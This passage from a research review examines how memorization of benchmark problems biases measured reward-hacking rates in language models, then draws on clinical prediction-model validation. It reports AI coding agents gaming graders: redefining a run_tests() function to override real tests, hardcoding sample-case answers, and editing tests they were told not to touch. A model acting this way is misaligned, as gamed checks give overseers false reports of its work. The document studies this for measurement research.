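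Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500 with the same set-up. Random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Qwen's score before this training depended heavily on the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. It solved 50.6% of the problems with the template and 72.2% without it. Removing the template therefore raised the score by 21.6 points, almost exactly as much as random rewards did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Much of the apparent learning may have been the model adapting to an unfamiliar format.

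To see what random rewards do when the model can't have seen the problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Their *RandomCalculation* set combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. For the 5-step and 10-step problems, they trained on 700 and tested on the other 300. This split is also ID-disjoint, but the test problems did not exist when the model was pretrained.

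The answers are often long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the researchers used a reward that gives partial credit. If a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

For a problem whose answer is about 8586.0004, the answer 8586 earns 0.9998 and the answer 8600 earns about 0.5.

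With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a small gain on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. Inverting the reward caused performance to collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, caused the gains on MATH-500. The comparison supports this, but it changes more than the model's exposure to the problems. It also uses long arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, different training problems, and a graded reward instead of an all-or-nothing one. A habit that helps with word problems might be useless for multiplying fractions.

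Shao and colleagues' results on the two AIME exams allow a closer comparison, because the training and the type of question are the same. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and training on correct answers did clearly better. Each exam has 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions, and this comparison isn't conclusive by itself. It is consistent with the completion probe, in which the model could complete some of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones.

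### Stored answers or existing habits

Shao and colleagues explain the gains differently. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code, and they argue that the gains come from training that makes it do this more often. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Before training, the model was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Prompting the model to use code also raised its accuracy, so writing code probably helps.

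But the shift toward code can't easily account for the whole gain. If accuracy stayed the same for each kind of answer, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would move the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer used code, the gain would be only 11.5 points, to 60.9%, while random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points. The rest must come from higher accuracy within each kind of answer, and memorization is one way to get it. The two explanations also overlap, since Wu and colleagues found working Python in some of Qwen's continuations of truncated questions. The model may have memorized some solutions as code.

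Both groups use clipping, which GRPO applies to restrain each update, to explain how random rewards can have a consistent effect. If the limit is 20%, the algorithm stops rewarding changes that take a token's probability more than 20% above or below its old value. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and either can take effect. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit matters. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, but according to Wu and colleagues, this one-sided limit leaves a small net upward push on tokens that were already very likely. They found that the digits of MATH-500 answers often had such high probabilities, while probabilities on the 10-step arithmetic were typically around 0.5.

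In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards amplify behaviours from pretraining because of this clipping bias. They therefore largely agree with Wu and colleagues about how the amplification works, but disagree about whether it affects general habits or particular answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive a bound on the clipping bias and argue that it is too small to teach the model anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which helps in some circumstances and not in others. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. But their experiments mainly use MATH-500, so they don't show whether such gains would carry over to new problems. The paper also cites Oertell and colleagues, who found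 that random rewards did not reliably help and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had run the evaluations.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs of retrieval. They first measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. A model that was getting better at mathematics in general would be unlikely to get worse at predicting the questions.

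Next, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems by scaling the activity of particular neurons in this part of the network.

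This is the most direct evidence for the memorization account. However, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. That rule would also include questions the model solved through better use of code, so the layers they identified might support both recall and code use. Their control benchmark, LiveMathBench, partly addresses this. The model improved slightly on it, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which they attribute to better formatting.

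Memorization best explains why Qwen completes old questions and why its gains shrink on new ones. Its habit of writing code explains why changing the prompt can raise its scores without any training, and less varied outputs may explain gains in models with little sign of contamination. A general habit should also help on problems the model has never seen, but a stored answer won't. Splitting by problem ID doesn't separate the two effects, because both raise the score on the test half.

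### Near-duplicates and shared sources

An ID split can also fail for reasons unrelated to pretraining, as the copied programs in the AlphaCode check suggest. Suppose the training half contains the problem of finding the kth smallest number in two sorted lists, and the test half contains the problem of finding their median. An ID split allows this because the problems have different IDs. But a program that solves the first needs only a few extra lines to solve the second, by using the same method to find the middle number or the middle two.

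Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) call such pairs semantic duplicates, meaning differently worded problems where learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a newer OLMo model, covering 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training sets. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and 76% of the Codeforces test problems. Standard filters look mainly for matching text, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

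Those first two figures may be too high. The researchers used a language model to judge up to 500 candidate matches per problem. In a hand-checked sample, the model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, errors alone could give almost any problem an apparent duplicate. A second check with a stronger model should have removed many of these errors, though probably not all.

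Their training experiments don't depend on that count. They divided benchmarks at random, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, training on exact copies of one half raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and 9 on the other. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, although the comparison benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. The model seems to have learned something specific to each benchmark, such as a recurring type of puzzle. Someone who tested only on the half left out of fine-tuning would have mistaken the gain for a broader skill.

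Shared sources cause a similar problem. In Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), *BAITBENCH*, AI agents build statistical models from tables of artificial data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here x is a list of measurements, βᵀx is the part that a model can legitimately learn from them, and b_e is an offset specific to the entity and unrelated to the measurements. The training and public test data share entities but no rows. An agent can therefore average an entity's values in the training data and use the result for that entity's test rows. This scores well on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new entities. Judges classified 82.5% of runs on this task as reward hacking, and 72.5% on another task where the test rows had near-copies in the training data.

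The researchers generated these tables themselves, so pretraining on the same rows can't explain the results. The closest equivalent in coding is a collection with many bug reports from one software project. A model that trains on some of them becomes familiar with the project, which makes the remaining bugs easier to fix even though each has its own ID.

The usual remedy is to split by group, keeping all versions of a problem, or all bugs from a project, in the same half. This reduces leakage from the training half to the test half much more than splitting by problem ID does. But if the base model saw the whole group in pretraining, it has already seen those problems, whichever half they are in.

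## In which direction does memorization bias a measured hacking rate?

Memorization raises accuracy but probably lowers a measured hacking rate, because familiar problems give the model fewer reasons to cheat than new ones do. No published study seems to have directly compared hacking on familiar and unfamiliar problems, so the direction of the bias is an inference. The size of the bias depends heavily on how researchers count hacks.

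### The measured rate as a weighted average

Suppose a model recalls the solutions to a share m of the test problems. Let h₁ be its hacking rate on those problems and h₂ its hacking rate on the rest, both as shares of all responses. The measured rate is

$$H = m\,h_1 + (1-m)\,h_2$$

A researcher who wants to know how the model behaves on new problems is really after h₂. The error is

$$H - h_2 = -m\,(h_2 - h_1)$$

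so the measured rate is too low whenever the model hacks less on problems it recalls, and the error grows with the share it recalls.

In an invented example, a model recalls 60% of the problems, hacks in 5% of its responses to those, and hacks in 45% of its responses to the others. Its measured rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 45% = 21%, but on fresh problems it would hack 45% of the time. Memorization also distorts comparisons between models. A second model with the same two hacking rates that recalled only 20% of the problems would score 37% and look much less honest, although both models would hack at the same rate on new problems.

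The bias gets worse if the researcher divides by passing responses instead of all responses. To see this, suppose also that every response to a recalled problem passes, and that the model honestly solves 20% of the problems it doesn't recall. For 100 responses, the invented numbers are:

| Responses | Hacks | Honest passes | Failures | Hacks as share of all responses | Hacks as share of passing responses |
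|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to recalled problems | 3 | 57 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 40 to other problems | 18 | 8 | 14 | 45% | 69% |
| All 100 | 21 | 65 | 14 | 21% | 24% |

A test made only of fresh problems would give the rates in the middle row. Memorization therefore lowers the measured rate by 24 points for all responses and by 45 points for passing ones. Responses to recalled problems make up 60% of all responses but 70% of passing ones (60 of 86), so they have more weight in the rate for passing responses.

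### Choosing the denominator

There is still a good argument for dividing by passing responses. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on their arithmetic game, Countdown-Code, then tested them on HumanEval and measured confirmed cheating as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. A solution that fails those tests has neither solved the problem nor fooled the grader. If such failures were included in the denominator, a model too weak to pass anything would look honest because its hacking rate would be zero.

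By this measure, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 4% before the training to 41% after it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 3% to 38%. HumanEval dates from 2021 and its solutions are easy to find online, so the models may have recited some of the honest passes in the denominator from memory. If so, the hacking rates on new problems would be even higher. The arithmetic game is much less affected by memorization, because a puzzle is just a few numbers and a target, and few of the possible puzzles can have appeared anywhere with a solution.

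The choice of denominator can double a published rate. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues found that 4.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The rate is 8.7% among submissions that passed the visible tests. They wanted to compare their result with the 5% rate Anthropic had published for the same model on Anthropic's own tasks, but they couldn't tell which denominator Anthropic had used.

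The hacking rate among passing solutions can fall close to zero when "passing" means passing the hidden tests. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 responses to 175 LiveCodeBench problems, written by a model after reinforcement learning. Sixty responses (8.6%) contained a hack, and in 56 of these the model had hardcoded the answers to sample cases. But 59 of the 60 failed the hidden tests, which catch hardcoded answers, so only one of the 566 passing responses (0.18%) contained a hack. Khalifa and colleagues instead count a solution as passing if it passes the visible tests, which hardcoded answers can satisfy. Researchers who report a rate among passing solutions therefore need to say which tests the solutions passed.

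### Errors from hidden test cases

Many studies count a program as a likely hack if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. This rule can go wrong in two opposite ways.

A recalled answer passes the hidden tests too, so it counts as honest work even though it doesn't show what the model would have done without the answer.

An honest mistake can look like a hack. Suppose a model writes a program for the median problem that works except when one of the lists is empty. It passes the visible tests ([1, 3] with [2], and [1, 2] with [3, 4]) but fails a hidden test with an empty list. The test results alone can't distinguish this program from one with hardcoded answers. For this reason, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model read each solution instead of treating a failed hidden test as proof of hacking.

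*EvilGenie* shows how often both errors occur. Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard problems from *LiveCodeBench* to each of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. In total, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. On inspection, seven of these were hacks and three were heuristics, meaning partial methods that happen to work on many of the tests. The other four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an edge case.

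The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test, visible and hidden. Claude Code also hardcoded answers to three problems whose tests were sound. At least two of those programs failed even the visible tests, so a rule that covers only passing submissions would have excluded them.

Language models that read the code did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cases, although only 12 cases were confirmed across all the problems. Such a judge can recognize an honest mistake, which removes one of the two errors. The other error remains because a memorized solution and a worked-out one may be the same code.

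Honest mistakes complicate any comparison between old and new problems, because a model makes them mostly on problems it has to work out and seldom on problems whose solutions it has memorized. If a researcher moved from old problems to new ones and relied on hidden tests alone to detect hacking, false alarms would rise along with real hacks, and the difference between the two measured hacking rates would exaggerate the effect of memorization.

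### When the honest route is closed

Nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* are what Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous. Either the tests accept only one of several valid outputs, or some test cases break the rules in the problem statement. The agents hacked far more on these:

| Agent | Hacks on 145 unambiguous problems | Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3 |
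| Gemini CLI | 1 | 2 |

The table leaves out heuristics, which Claude Code used on 20.7% of the unambiguous problems. Including them would raise its hacking rate on those problems about elevenfold, so the definition of a hack affects this agent's rate even more than the choice of denominator does.

Recall should affect the two columns differently. An agent that remembers how to solve an unambiguous problem can submit that solution instead of hacking. Codex solved 77.2% of these problems without hacking, and some of that success may have come from memory. An agent that remembers a valid method for an ambiguous problem may still produce a valid output that the tests reject. To pass, it would have to remember the outputs the tests expect or a program that produces them. The ambiguous problems are therefore less sensitive to recall, but there are only nine of them, so the estimate is very rough.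 Some of the hacks are also debatable, since an agent that changes an overly strict test to accept all correct answers has arguably improved it.

Gabor and colleagues also tested several generations of models on the same problems with the same tools. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the hacking rate fell over time. They warn that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks as the models improved. Memorization could also contribute to the decline, since a newer model is more likely to have seen these problems in training. Either effect could lower the measured rate without making the model more honest.

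*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes test cases from *LiveCodeBench* and SWE-bench so that they are wrong or contradict each other. A program that follows the problem statement can't pass, so a pass is evidence of cheating. For the median problem, an altered test might require the answer 3 for the lists [1, 3] and [2]. A model that remembers the standard solution will return 2 and fail.

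This design solves part of the memorization problem, since recalling the original solution can't produce a pass that looks like honest work. Recall may still make the model more or less likely to cheat. A model that knows the correct answer is 2 might trust its program and leave the test alone. It might also recognize the altered test as a mistake and "correct" it, which would count as cheating. Gabor and colleagues note that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* were corrections of this sort. The agents had been told not to change the tests, but a programmer might welcome the correction.

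Hacking rates on impossible tests also vary too much to stand in for the rate on ordinary new problems. Khalifa and colleagues cite cheating rates of up to 76% for leading models on the more realistic tasks. On the altered *LiveCodeBench* problems, Gabor and colleagues cite about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 44% and 33% on their own ambiguous problems. They suggest that models are more willing to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. An ordinary new problem has an honest solution, which the model may or may not find, so h₂ could differ from all of these figures.

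### Hacking rate and attempt rate

A researcher can also measure the attempt rate, which is easy in the LeetCode environment from the first section, where Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the loophole. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model's program defines a function with the same name, that definition replaces the real tests, and the program earns the same reward as a correct solution as long as it passes the model's own tests. When testing the trained model, the researchers use other names for the function, so a model that had only learned to write "run_tests" would gain nothing.

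The researchers first described this experiment in a December 2025 blog post. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After training with the loophole, its hacking rate on the test problems was about 79%. These responses passed the model's own tests but would have failed the real ones. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still overrode the tests, so the attempt rate was about 93%.

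The two rates are closely related. If every override works, and s is the share of overriding responses whose program is correct anyway, then

$$\text{hacking rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times (1 - s)$$

In this experiment, s was 14/93, or about 15%, so the hacking rate was 93% × 0.85, or 79%. Suppose the model had memorized solutions to half of the test problems during pretraining, and that it submitted them but overrode the tests as often as before. Then s would rise to about 58%, and the hacking rate would fall from 79% to about 40%, even though the attempt rate would still be 93%.

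Something similar happens when the problems differ in difficulty. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same environment to test ways of suppressing hacking. In three of their runs, the method failed and hacking became widespread. They tested the resulting models on 353 LeetCode problems not used in the reinforcement learning, and sorted the problems by how often an earlier version of the model had solved them.

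| Problems | Correct | Hacking rate | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 97.5% | 1.9% | 98.6% |
| Hardest third | 60.3% | 31.8% | 94.0% |

The models overrode the tests almost every time, on both easy and hard problems. But a researcher who looked only at the hacking rate on the easy problems would have concluded that the models hardly hacked. If recalled problems behave like easy ones, a contaminated test set would hide hacking in the same way.

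The attempt rate is less stable when a model has only begun to hack. The earlier version, from which Li and colleagues started these runs, overrode the tests in 15.1% of responses to the easiest third and 30.3% of responses to the hardest third. At that stage the model tried to hack about twice as often on hard problems, so memorization could lower its attempt rate too. (The earlier version's hacking rate on the easiest third was zero, but only because the researchers used its own correct answers to choose those problems.)

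Counting attempts also requires a hack that leaves a clear trace. A program that redefines the test function is easy to spot, but a heuristic that works on most of the tests takes judgement to classify. Li and colleagues point out that even a clear trace doesn't establish intent, since a programmer might write a test function to check their own code. The 0.09% rate before training suggests that Qwen3-4B rarely wrote one for innocent reasons.

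### How the loophole study split its problems

How much recall could have affected the 79% depends partly on where the test problems came from. They belong to the collection by Xia and colleagues, whose own test set contains only problems released after 1 July 2024. In their 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues describe a different split and do not mention dates. They kept the 1,230 medium and hard problems that Qwen3-4B failed at least once in 16 tries, and used 992 for training and 238 for testing.

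The 2025 version also had 992 training problems, but only 113 test problems, and there are signs that its split was not random. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems and only about 12% of the test problems. The training set should have been harder, because the researchers had removed the problems that the model always solved from that set but not from the test set. A test set of newer problems would explain the lower score, because newer problems may be harder or less familiar. The published description doesn't confirm that the researchers split the problems by date.

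Even a split by date would not have guaranteed unseen problems, because Xia and colleagues' collection ends in March 2025 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. The most recent problems, though, may have appeared too late to enter Qwen3's training data.

The model's low starting score puts a rough limit on the bias. A model that fully recalls a solution should be able to solve the problem, so m can't be much larger than the 12% of problems the model solves before training. If it solved all of those from memory, and none of its responses to them were hacks, the hacking rate on fresh problems would have been 79%/0.88, or about 90%, which is a modest correction to an already very high rate. The limit could be too low if reinforcement learning made memorized solutions easier to recall, as it may have done in the contamination experiments in the previous section.

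The same reasoning supports discarding problems that the model always solves, as Wong and colleagues did for both halves of their 2026 split. They did this to leave room for improvement, but it also removes the problems that the model is most likely to have memorized. It doesn't remove partly memorized problems, and the problems that remain are harder, on average, than LeetCode problems overall.

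### Evidence from difficulty

Most of the evidence that h₂ is higher than h₁ comes from experiments on difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games (Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle) with planted opportunities to cheat. Each game was made harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses or adding disks. The hacking rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. The individual rates are rough because each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs. The games are still useful evidence because their rules stayed the same while the difficulty changed.

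Khalifa and colleagues saw similar behaviour in o4-mini, the model that wrote their sample solutions. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer. Hacks in *X-Coder* also cluster among failures, with 59 in the 134 responses that failed and one in the 566 that passed. This clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program with hardcoded answers will nearly always fail the hidden tests, even if the model could have solved the problem honestly.

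One comparison suggests that harder problems don't always lead to more hacking. After reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 38% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, but in only 14% of those for LeetCode problems, which are harder. The two benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including the kind of program they require, so this doesn't refute the results from the games.

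Difficulty is also an imperfect substitute for familiarity. It is a reasonable one for a hack such as overriding the tests, because a correct program can't count as a hack whether the model remembered it or worked it out. It is less reliable for the model's decision to try a hack. Memory might also make some hacks easier. A model that remembers a problem's expected outputs but not the method could hardcode them, which would make h₁ higher than h₂ and reverse the bias.

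Training can make recall less effective at preventing hacking. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions as they learned to hack. If a model stops using what it remembers, its hacking rate on familiar problems will approach its rate on new ones, and the bias will shrink. In Li and colleagues' runs, however, the models kept writing correct solutions, solving 97.5% of the easiest problems while overriding almost every test.

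### Familiar problems in the training half

Memorization can also affect the hacking rate earlier, by changing what the model learns during reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a hack gains most when the model's other answers to the same problem fail. If k out of K answers pass the grader, Li and colleagues show that the push toward an undetected hack has size

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

With 16 answers per problem, a passing hack's normalized advantage is 3.75 when it is the only answer that passes, 0.97 when eight answers pass, and zero when all of them do. If a model remembers the solution to a training problem and most of its answers pass without hacking, an occasional hack earns little or no extra reinforcement.

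Wong and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Without measures against hacking, every run on the hardest set became a hacking run, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set.

Part of this difference may come from how Wong and colleagues define a hacking run. They mainly count a run as hacking when its hacks outnumber its correct responses. A model that solved 55% of its training problems could override the tests every time and still fall short, because at most 45% of its responses would count as hacks. The starting score on the easiest set was already 49%, so a small improvement could have kept some runs below the threshold no matter how often they overrode the tests. Counting how often those models tried to override the tests would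 show whether they had learned less hacking.

If easier training problems reduce hacking, familiar ones may too, and the model would then hack less on every kind of test. A fresh test set would give an accurate hacking rate for that model, but it would underestimate how much a model would learn to hack from the same loophole if its training problems were new to it.

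## What does the validation of clinical prediction models teach about splitting by time?

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of an outcome, such as catching an infection during a hospital stay. Researchers build them from the records of past patients, and doctors use them on future ones, so medical statisticians have spent decades studying which tests show that a model will keep working. Altman and Royston (2000), in *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model?*, note that validating a model usually means establishing that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data produced it. "Other patients" is as loose a phrase as "held-out problems", because the patients could come from the same ward in the same month or from another country ten years later.

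### From a random split to live use

Suppose a hospital has five years of admission records and wants to predict infections. It can test its model in several ways, which differ in how much the test cases share with the training cases.

| Test | What is new to the model | What the test still shares with training |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of admissions | The admission | Hospital, period, practices, and some of the patients |
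| Split by patient | The patient | Hospital, period, practices |
| Split by time | The period | Hospital, and some returning patients |
| Another hospital | The hospital and its practices | Often the period |
| Live use | Incoming patients and the live data feed | Hospital, if the model came from there |

Moons, Altman and colleagues (2015) rank some ways of validating a prediction model in *Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis*, the explanation that accompanies the TRIPOD reporting guideline. They call a random split a weak and inefficient form of internal validation, weak because the two parts differ only by chance and inefficient because the model is fitted to only part of the data. They prefer cross-validation or similar methods, which use all of the data by repeatedly resampling it. They also rate a split by time or location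 above a random one because the two parts can then differ in ways that are not random. A split by time falls between internal validation and external validation, which uses a separate set of data. Steyerberg goes further in *Validation in prediction research* and concludes that researchers should stop using random splits to validate prediction models.

The current guideline, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), has no such ranking. It replaced the 2015 checklist with one that also covers machine learning, but it tells researchers what to report, not how to design a study. It asks for the dates of the data, how the researchers split the data, and any differences between the training and test sets. For background on most items, it still refers readers to the 2015 explanation.

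Researchers can split data by both hospital and time. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* (2026) uses Malaysian records of a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. The training set has 16,986 patients treated at 18 hospitals between 2007 and 2018. One test set has 4,246 patients from five other hospitals in the same years, and another has 8,289 patients treated at 25 hospitals in 2019 and 2020. At least seven of those 25 hospitals had no patients in the training set, so the later test set differs from it in both hospitals and period. Scoring the later patients from the training hospitals separately would show the effect of time more clearly.

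### Patient-disjoint and ID-disjoint splits

Many patients enter hospital more than once. If researchers split the data by admission, the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, and a model could do well because it has learned about that patient. The glossary in the TRIPOD+AI statement therefore rules out any overlap in participants between the two sets. A split that meets this rule is patient-disjoint, and it closely resembles the ID-disjoint split of coding problems.

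Patient-disjoint and ID-disjoint splits also share a weakness. If a hospital's doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect an infection, a model can learn that the mere presence of a test result predicts infection. This will work equally well for the patients in both halves of a patient-disjoint split. If the hospital later starts testing everyone on arrival, the presence of a result will no longer predict infection. The split can't reveal this in advance, because the same ordering habits shaped both halves. Similarly, the two halves of an ID-disjoint split can share a website, a period and a style of test case.

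A clinical split gives much stronger assurance that the test cases are new to the model. Most clinical prediction models are regressions or similar methods that start with no knowledge of any patient, so the test patients are new to the model as long as no patient is in both halves. A base model has already been trained on much of the web before anyone splits the problems, so it may have seen the test problems even if no problem ID appears in both halves.

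Splitting by patient and splitting by time can also conflict. If a hospital tests a model on its latest year of data, some of those patients will also appear in the training years. Removing them excludes repeat patients, who may be sicker than average. Removing every new coding problem that resembles an old one involves a similar trade-off, because the remaining problems may be unusually strange or hard.

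### Separating the passage of time from the supply of data

A model may score lower on a new test than on an old one for reasons unrelated to the cases. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2013 to 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021, they ran it daily on current patients without showing the scores to the doctors and nurses.

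The training data came from a research database that receives hospital records a day to a week late, after several programs have cleaned and rearranged them. The live model needed data sooner, so the team built a feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The live test on 2020–21 patients therefore differed from an earlier test on 2019–20 data in both period and data source. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers waited until the research database had received those patients' records, then extracted them again from that database.

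They report the AUROC and the Brier score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops the infection a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient develops the infection and 0 if not, so lower is better.

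| Patients and data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The middle row splits the total loss in AUROC into a part due to time and a part due to the data supply:

$$\underbrace{0.778-0.767}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(0.778-0.783)}_{\text{time}} + \underbrace{(0.783-0.767)}_{\text{data supply}} = -0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011$$

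By this calculation, the model ranked patients slightly better in the later year, even though that year fell in the middle of a pandemic. The faster feed accounts for the whole loss. But the 95% interval for the overall loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss. The two test years contain only 157 and 188 infections, too few to measure a difference of one or two hundredths precisely.

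The change in Brier score is clearer, and most of it came with the move to the second year. However, infections occurred in about 0.6% of stays, so giving every patient a risk of 0.6% would produce a Brier score of about 0.006, far better than the model's 0.163. The researchers used each patient's highest score during the stay, and these scores are much too high to read as probabilities. With so few infections, the Brier score is close to the average squared score, so the rise mainly means that the model gave higher scores in the second year.

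Ötles and colleagues' method is more useful here than their result. They put the cases from both periods through the same process, and a researcher can do that with coding problems too. If new problems come with fewer test cases than old ones, or with a different grader, the difference in hacking rates reflects both the problems' age and how they were collected and graded. The disguised-code experiment had this weakness because its older and newer bug reports came from two benchmarks.

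The research database also had information that the live feed lacked, because some entries arrived late and staff can backdate measurements such as blood pressure. A test on old records may therefore use information that nobody had when the prediction was due, which is probably the nearest clinical equivalent of a leaked answer.

### Why a stable ranking can hide a wrong rate

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed models for much longer. They used different statistical and machine-learning methods to build seven models that predicted which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each one on the next nine years of admissions.

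All seven models maintained their discrimination, the ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, which is measured with the AUROC. But their calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, declined. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each and ten of them suffer kidney damage, it is well calibrated for that group. If better care later reduces the number to seven in a similar group, the model's predictions are too high, even if it still ranks everyone in the right order.

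Every model increasingly overpredicted risk, and the overprediction was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), which also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, links the overprediction to falling event rates. The size of the error grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

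More recent evidence from systems in use is consistent with this. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that calibration consistently worsened before discrimination did. The decline in calibration was more strongly associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. This partly disagrees with Ötles and colleagues, who found that the change in Brier score came mostly with the new year rather than the live feed. Neither study shows which cause matters more in general, and the 2026 result is only an association.

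A hacking rate is an absolute quantity, like a predicted risk. Tests on old problems might rank five models correctly by how often they hack but underestimate the rate for all five. A researcher who checked only whether the ranking held up on new problems would miss the error.

### One sepsis model, tested by outsiders

Epic, which sells software for hospital records, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold the researchers examined,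 the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

The new hospital may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers and Epic also defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise. Billing codes give little information about when sepsis began, and a warning is useful only if it comes early. Two teams that measure hacking with different graders would have the same difficulty comparing their rates.

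The choice of inputs may also have contributed. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can look accurate without adding to what doctors already know.

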